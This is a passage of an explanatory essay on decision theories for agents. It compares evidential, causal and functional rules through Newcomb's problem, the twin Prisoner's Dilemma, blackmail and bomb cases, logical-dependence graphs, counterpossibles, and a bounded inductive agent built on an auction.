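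Joyce's view lets the agent be certain that it will take the ten, as long as that certainty isn't part of its reason for taking it. That would be enough for a person, who has other ways to tell that ten is more than five. But the view alone doesn't separate good choices from bad ones, because the belief that leads the program to take the five is also self-fulfilling.

Neither view helps the first agent at Troll Bridge, because its proof contains no probabilities for crossing or wading. The proof starts from the assumption that the agent crosses and derives what follows. An agent that made no predictions about itself would still have to consider each of its options in a similar way.

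## Accounts of what would happen otherwise

The agent at Troll Bridge needed a better way to work out what would result from each option, including the one it rejected. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several methods, and two cases show most of the differences between them.

In the first case, an agent plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both players are deterministic programs with the same inputs, so they will make the same move, but neither move has any effect on the other. The agent's payoffs are:

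| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The second case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

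| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The lower row is better in every column of both tables, but an agent that chooses the lower row will usually be in the right-hand column.

### Three rules

The three best-known rules all choose the act a with the highest expected value, but they calculate that value differently:

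$$\text{evidential: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid A = a]$$

$$\text{causal: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{do}(A = a)]$$

$$\text{functional: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{do}(F = a)]$$

V is the value of the outcome, A is the agent's act, and F is the output of its decision procedure given what it has observed.

Under evidential decision theory, the agent works out what it would expect if it learned that it had done a. Under causal decision theory, it works out what would happen if it intervened to do a. In Judea Pearl's version, a graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. The agent sets the act variable A to a, removes the arrows into A, and recalculates only what lies downstream. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) intervenes on a variable F for the decision procedure instead of on the act. F has an arrow to everything that computes the same procedure, so changing F changes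 the agent's act, its copy's act and an accurate predictor's forecast.

Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates, and q the probability that the opaque box is full. The rules then give these expected values:

| Rule | Cooperate | Defect | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 2 | 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | 2p | 2p + 1 | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| Functional | 2 | 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

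An agent that follows the causal rule defects and takes both boxes, whatever p and q are. Two copies that follow it get 1 each instead of 2. Many decision theorists accept this result because, they argue, the predictor has already filled the boxes or left them empty, and her scheme rewards irrational people.

The causal rule also recommends different choices at different times, even when the agent's goals stay the same. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that follows the rule and is about to be copied. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it will make itself cooperate, because this causes both copies to cooperate. If it can rewrite itself only afterward, it will decline, because the change no longer affects the other copy.

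The evidential and functional rules can lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something that doesn't depend on the decision. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Of people with the lesion, 99% get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Smokers then have an 11% chance of avoiding cancer, compared with 89% for non-smokers, so the agent should abstain under the evidential rule. Under the causal rule, the agent should smoke, because abstaining doesn't remove the lesion. The agent should also smoke under the functional rule, because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision.

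Ellery Eells defended the evidential rule by arguing that an agent who notices a craving already has the bad news, so smoking adds no more. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the same defence can lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The evidential rule also still has the problem raised by the choice between banknotes, where an agent certain of what it will do can't condition on doing anything else.

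### Drawing the graph

The functional rule needs a graph of logical dependence, which shows how changing the output of one calculation would affect everything else. Nobody has a general method for drawing one. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given and call finding it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An experimenter can test a causal graph by changing the cause and watching the effect, but can't test a logical graph this way, because a fixed program always gives the same output for the same input.

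Two reasonable graphs conflict in the following case. The agent and its opponent both run a subroutine S that picks a move. The agent's program plays that move, while the opponent's program logs it before playing it. The programs differ, but they always make the same move.

- The first graph treats the outputs of the two programs as separate nodes, each with an arrow from S. An intervention on the agent's output cuts its arrow from S and leaves the opponent alone. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects.
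- The second graph ignores the log and treats the two programs as one procedure with an arrow to both moves. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates.

Both graphs are consistent with everything the players will ever do, so observing the players can't show which graph is right. The players do better if both use the second graph, but that can't justify choosing it, because the same reasoning would let an agent draw an arrow from its decision to anything it wanted to control.

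Recognising identical programs wouldn't be enough. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. If the graph includes this link between the two moves, cooperating has an expected value of 1.6 and defecting 1.4. The agent defects if the graph omits the link.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there may be no right graph. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it wherever an ordinary one shows it. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the two calculators run different algorithms. If it means "positive", they run the same one. The circuits alone don't determine what the sign means, so whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm may depend on how someone interprets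 the predictor's symbols. Demski replied that this kind of indeterminacy affects other decision theories too, citing the trouble evidential decision theory has with programs that can prove too much about their own actions, and that functional decision theory is at least an attempt to address it. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't identify the right graph.

### Paying blackmailers and burning to death

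Even if somebody supplied the graph, the functional rule would still give advice that many philosophers reject, because of how it handles observations. Like an updateless agent, an agent that follows the rule picks whichever response to an observation would be best overall, counting the response's effect on whether the observation occurs.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply functional decision theory to a blackmailer who can release a secret that would cost the agent $1,000,000. She demands $1,000 to keep it quiet, but only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 9 in 10,000 of the agents who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying always costs $1,000. An agent that follows functional decision theory therefore refuses, even after it has received the threat and refusing means losing $1,000,000.

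*On Functional Decision Theory* (Wolfgang Schwarz, 2018) calls such advice insane. Schwarz had refereed a paper on the theory for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, though *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. In Schwarz's version of the blackmail case, paying $1 once would prevent ruin, and the agent knows that nothing like this will happen again. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes. A defender answered that the person reading the letter might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, and that the decision to pay or refuse determines whether that person is real. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

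Schwarz also questions the claim that functional agents do better. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do better than those who don't. Functional agents do better only if we also count the cases where they never receive a letter. An engineer could get much of that benefit by giving a causal agent different goals, such as enough pride to prefer ruin to paying. In the copy dilemma, suppose an agent cares about its copy's payoff as much as its own. If the copy cooperates, the agent gets 4 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If the copy defects, it gets 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. The causal rule therefore tells it to cooperate too. Changing the agent's goals doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises.

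Schwarz's strangest case is a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man's father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, so it recommends that he have them and be miserable. One commenter objected that a family of such men could never have started. Schwarz replied that the father only probably followed the theory, and that he didn't see how agents who follow it do better in this case, even statistically.

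In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent must take one of two boxes, and taking the right-hand one costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put a bomb in the left-hand box if she expected the agent to take the right-hand one. The agent can see the bomb and a note confirming that prediction. Under the functional rule, the agent should still take the left-hand box and burn to death. Judged beforehand, always taking the left-hand box is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶, because it saves $100 and almost never kills. MacAskill thinks this earlier judgment is irrelevant to an agent who already knows what each box will do.

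Demski replied that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do over that whole process. Another participant noticed that the problem leaves open what the agent saw in the predictor's simulation. If the simulated agent saw an empty left-hand box, the visible bomb shows that the predictor made a mistake, and the real agent can safely adopt the policy of going right whenever it sees a bomb.

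The two sides agree on all the figures in these cases but disagree about whether to judge an act by what the agent knows now or a policy by what it knew earlier. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. A designer has some reason to take the earlier standpoint, since they must choose a design before the letters arrive. MacAskill replies that the best design depends on what the world contains and will probably be messier than any of the three rules.

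MacAskill also argues that the functional rule often fails to recommend taking one box, although that recommendation was much of its appeal. Suppose the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and is right 60% of the time. By the evidential rule, taking one box is worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $401,000. But nationality isn't a computation of the agent's decision, so the functional rule recommends taking both. Demski suggested accepting that result. MacAskill then argues that if a crude process gradually became more like a predictor, a tiny change would at some point have to reverse the rule's advice.

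### How the prediction works

Two papers from 2026 focus on the predictor rather than the rules. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, measures how well a theory does by the average payoff if a policy-maker could make a whole population follow it. A person's act can't affect the earlier prediction, but the theory they follow might affect both the act and the prediction.

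Suppose the policy-maker moves everyone from evidential to causal decision theory. Each person gains the small prize x by taking the clear box as well. But the probability that the predictor expects both boxes rises by some amount Δ, which costs Δ times the large prize z. Causal decision theory therefore does better only if

$$\Delta < \frac{x}{z} = \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001$$

If the predictor relies on nationality, teaching people a new theory doesn't change the evidence she uses, and the causal population is $1,000 per person richer. If she follows their reasoning closely enough for Δ to be 0.98, the evidential population is $979,000 per person richer. Under Sjölander's assumptions, any other theory that makes everyone take one box scores the same as evidential theory.

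This makes part of the disagreement measurable. A researcher could teach causal decision theory to a random half of a group and compare the predictions for the two halves. The comparison would help a policy-maker rank theories, but a person standing in front of the boxes isn't choosing a theory for a population.

In Newcomb's problem, the evidential rule favours taking one box when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes predictors who could achieve this today with ordinary statistics, and thinks it's rational to take both boxes in those cases. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, a participant can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation, and the causal rule then favours one box.

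Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant and, if she is the simulation, wants the real participant to get the money. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she isn't, an average gain of $499,500. Anyone with a program's code and inputs can simulate the program, so this is the realistic version of the problem for software, although simulating a person is far beyond present technology.

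Neal recommends defecting in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument about simulations wouldn't lead two exact copies to cooperate either. Whichever copy an agent is, its move has no effect on the other's, so an agent following the causal rule still defects. Neal therefore treats the Prisoner's Dilemma differently from Newcomb's problem, although David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem.

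### Supposing the impossible

Another problem with the functional rule is that it uses counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible. If the agent's procedure outputs "cooperate" on a given input, it can no more output "defect" on that input than 6,288 + 1,048 can equal something other than 7,336.

In Lewis's 1973 account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. If A is true in no possible world, the condition holds trivially, so every conditional with an impossible antecedent (a counterpossible) is true. If an agent's procedure outputs "cooperate" as a matter of logic, it outputs "defect" in no possible world. "If my procedure output 'defect', I would get 3" and "if my procedure output 'defect', I would get 0" are then both true. These conditionals are no more useful to the agent than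 the ordinary implications that misled it about the banknotes.

Other philosophers add impossible worlds, where contradictions or false mathematics can hold, so that some claims about what would follow from an impossibility can be true and others false. Daniel Nolan gave an example in 1997. It seems true that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is impossible, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and it seems false that they would have cared. Impossible worlds allow for this difference, provided that the children don't care in the nearest world where Hobbes succeeds.

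But somebody has to decide which impossible world is nearest, because impossible-worlds semantics permits different rankings. In the example of the cooperating agent and its copy, there is one impossible world where the agent's program outputs "defect" while the copy's identical program outputs "cooperate", and the agent gets 3. In another, both output "defect", and the agent gets 1. The first world changes less of what the two machines do, while the second preserves the principle that identical programs give identical outputs. Choosing which is nearer amounts to drawing the graph of logical dependence. MacAskill suspects that the nearest world with different arithmetic would also have different physics, and perhaps no atoms, which is not what an agent should picture when it considers defecting.

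Timothy Williamson defends Lewis's trivial reading. He thinks people reject some counterpossibles because, after accepting "if A, then B", they habitually reject "if A, then not B". This habit is safe as long as A is possible. He also argues that terms for the same thing should be interchangeable in such sentences. If the procedure's output is "cooperate", then "if the output were 'defect'" becomes "if 'cooperate' were 'defect'", and nobody has a useful opinion about what would follow from that.

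Schwarz makes a similar point about proofs by contradiction. Mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If the functional rule treats suppositions this way, every output leads to every result. If it doesn't, the agent stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something they entail, so its beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. It's also unclear whether the agent should hold fixed its procedure's output on other problems. If it doesn't, it might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

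Yudkowsky and Soares regard all this as a technical difficulty. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that assumption may well be contradictory. But the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, so the example doesn't help with the agent's hardest case, in which it already knows its own output. None of these accounts of counterpossibles is enough by itself for an agent to decide what to do.

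### Options that keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses no counterfactuals. Its agent faces a long series of decisions. In round t, the agent chooses an option, estimates the payoff as eₜ and receives rₜ. The theory assigns no payoff to the options the agent didn't take.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within some time limit. In each round a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a payoff hₜ. A bounded rational inductive agent meets two conditions. First, it doesn't overestimate in the long run:

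$$\limsup_{T \to \infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \;\le\; 0$$

Second, it needs a good reason to keep ignoring a hypothesis that promises more than its own estimate. If this happens in infinitely many rounds, there must be a set M of test rounds, in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended, such that

$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T}(r_t - h_t) \;\to\; -\infty$$

as T runs through the rounds in which the hypothesis promised more. In other words, the hypothesis has to keep breaking its promises when the agent follows it.

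An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the lower of its wealth and the payoff it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the payoff. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual payoff. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up without limit, so none stays out of the auction forever.

In this run of the copy dilemma, one of two hypotheses recommends defecting and promises 3, and the other recommends cooperating and promises 2. Each starts with a wealth of 3 and gets an allowance of 1/(2n) after round n. The copies have the same history, so they always make the same move.

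| Round | "Defect" bids | "Cooperate" bids | Both copies | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | Defect | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | Cooperate | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.00 | Cooperate | 2 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 2.00 | Cooperate | 2 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 2.00 | Defect | 1 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 2.00 | Cooperate | 2 |

"Defect" wins again in rounds 34 and 249, and then not until after round 1,800. Each time it promises 3 and delivers 1.

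The two conditions imply the same outcome without the auction. "Cooperate, and get 2" is always correct against an exact copy, so the agent has no grounds for ignoring it, and its estimate must be at least 2 in all but finitely many rounds. Since the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run, its average payoff must also reach 2, which requires it to cooperate almost always. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor's errors are random, taking one box pays $990,000 on average and taking both pays $11,000, so the agent learns to take one box without having to decide whether its choice affects the prediction.

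The argument works only if the predictor foresees the tests. If she knows only that the agent usually takes one box, she will fill the opaque box, and the agent will get $1,001,000 on the rare occasion when it tests taking both. It may then learn to take both, just as the aspiring security guard learned to steal.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and nothing otherwise. An agent that correctly predicted its own choice would always see more value in the option it was not going to choose. Their agent finds that the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it, and settles on the first.

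Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, which here means the gap between its payoff and the payoff another option would have given. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, the amount it left behind. An agent that always takes both boxes gets 0.25 and has no regret, so minimising regret would mean choosing the smaller payoff.

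The theory predicts much less when the agents aren't copies of each other. Two such agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma can settle into cooperation, or come arbitrarily close to any other mixture of outcomes that gives each more than the payoff of 1 it could guarantee by defecting. FairBot's proofs single out cooperation, but FairBot has to read its opponent's code.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise the maximum payoff, and the agent would never test it. Like random exploration, these tests can be dangerous. If a hypothesis keeps recommending a disastrous act and promising a high payoff, the agent has to keep testing it, though less and less often. The theory assumes that payoffs stay between fixed limits and that the agent cares only about the current round, so it cannot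 account for an accident that ends the series of rounds.

Both conditions concern only the long run, so an agent can do anything in the first million rounds and still meet them. An agent that faces Newcomb's problem once, with no record of similar choices, can take one box or both without violating the theory.
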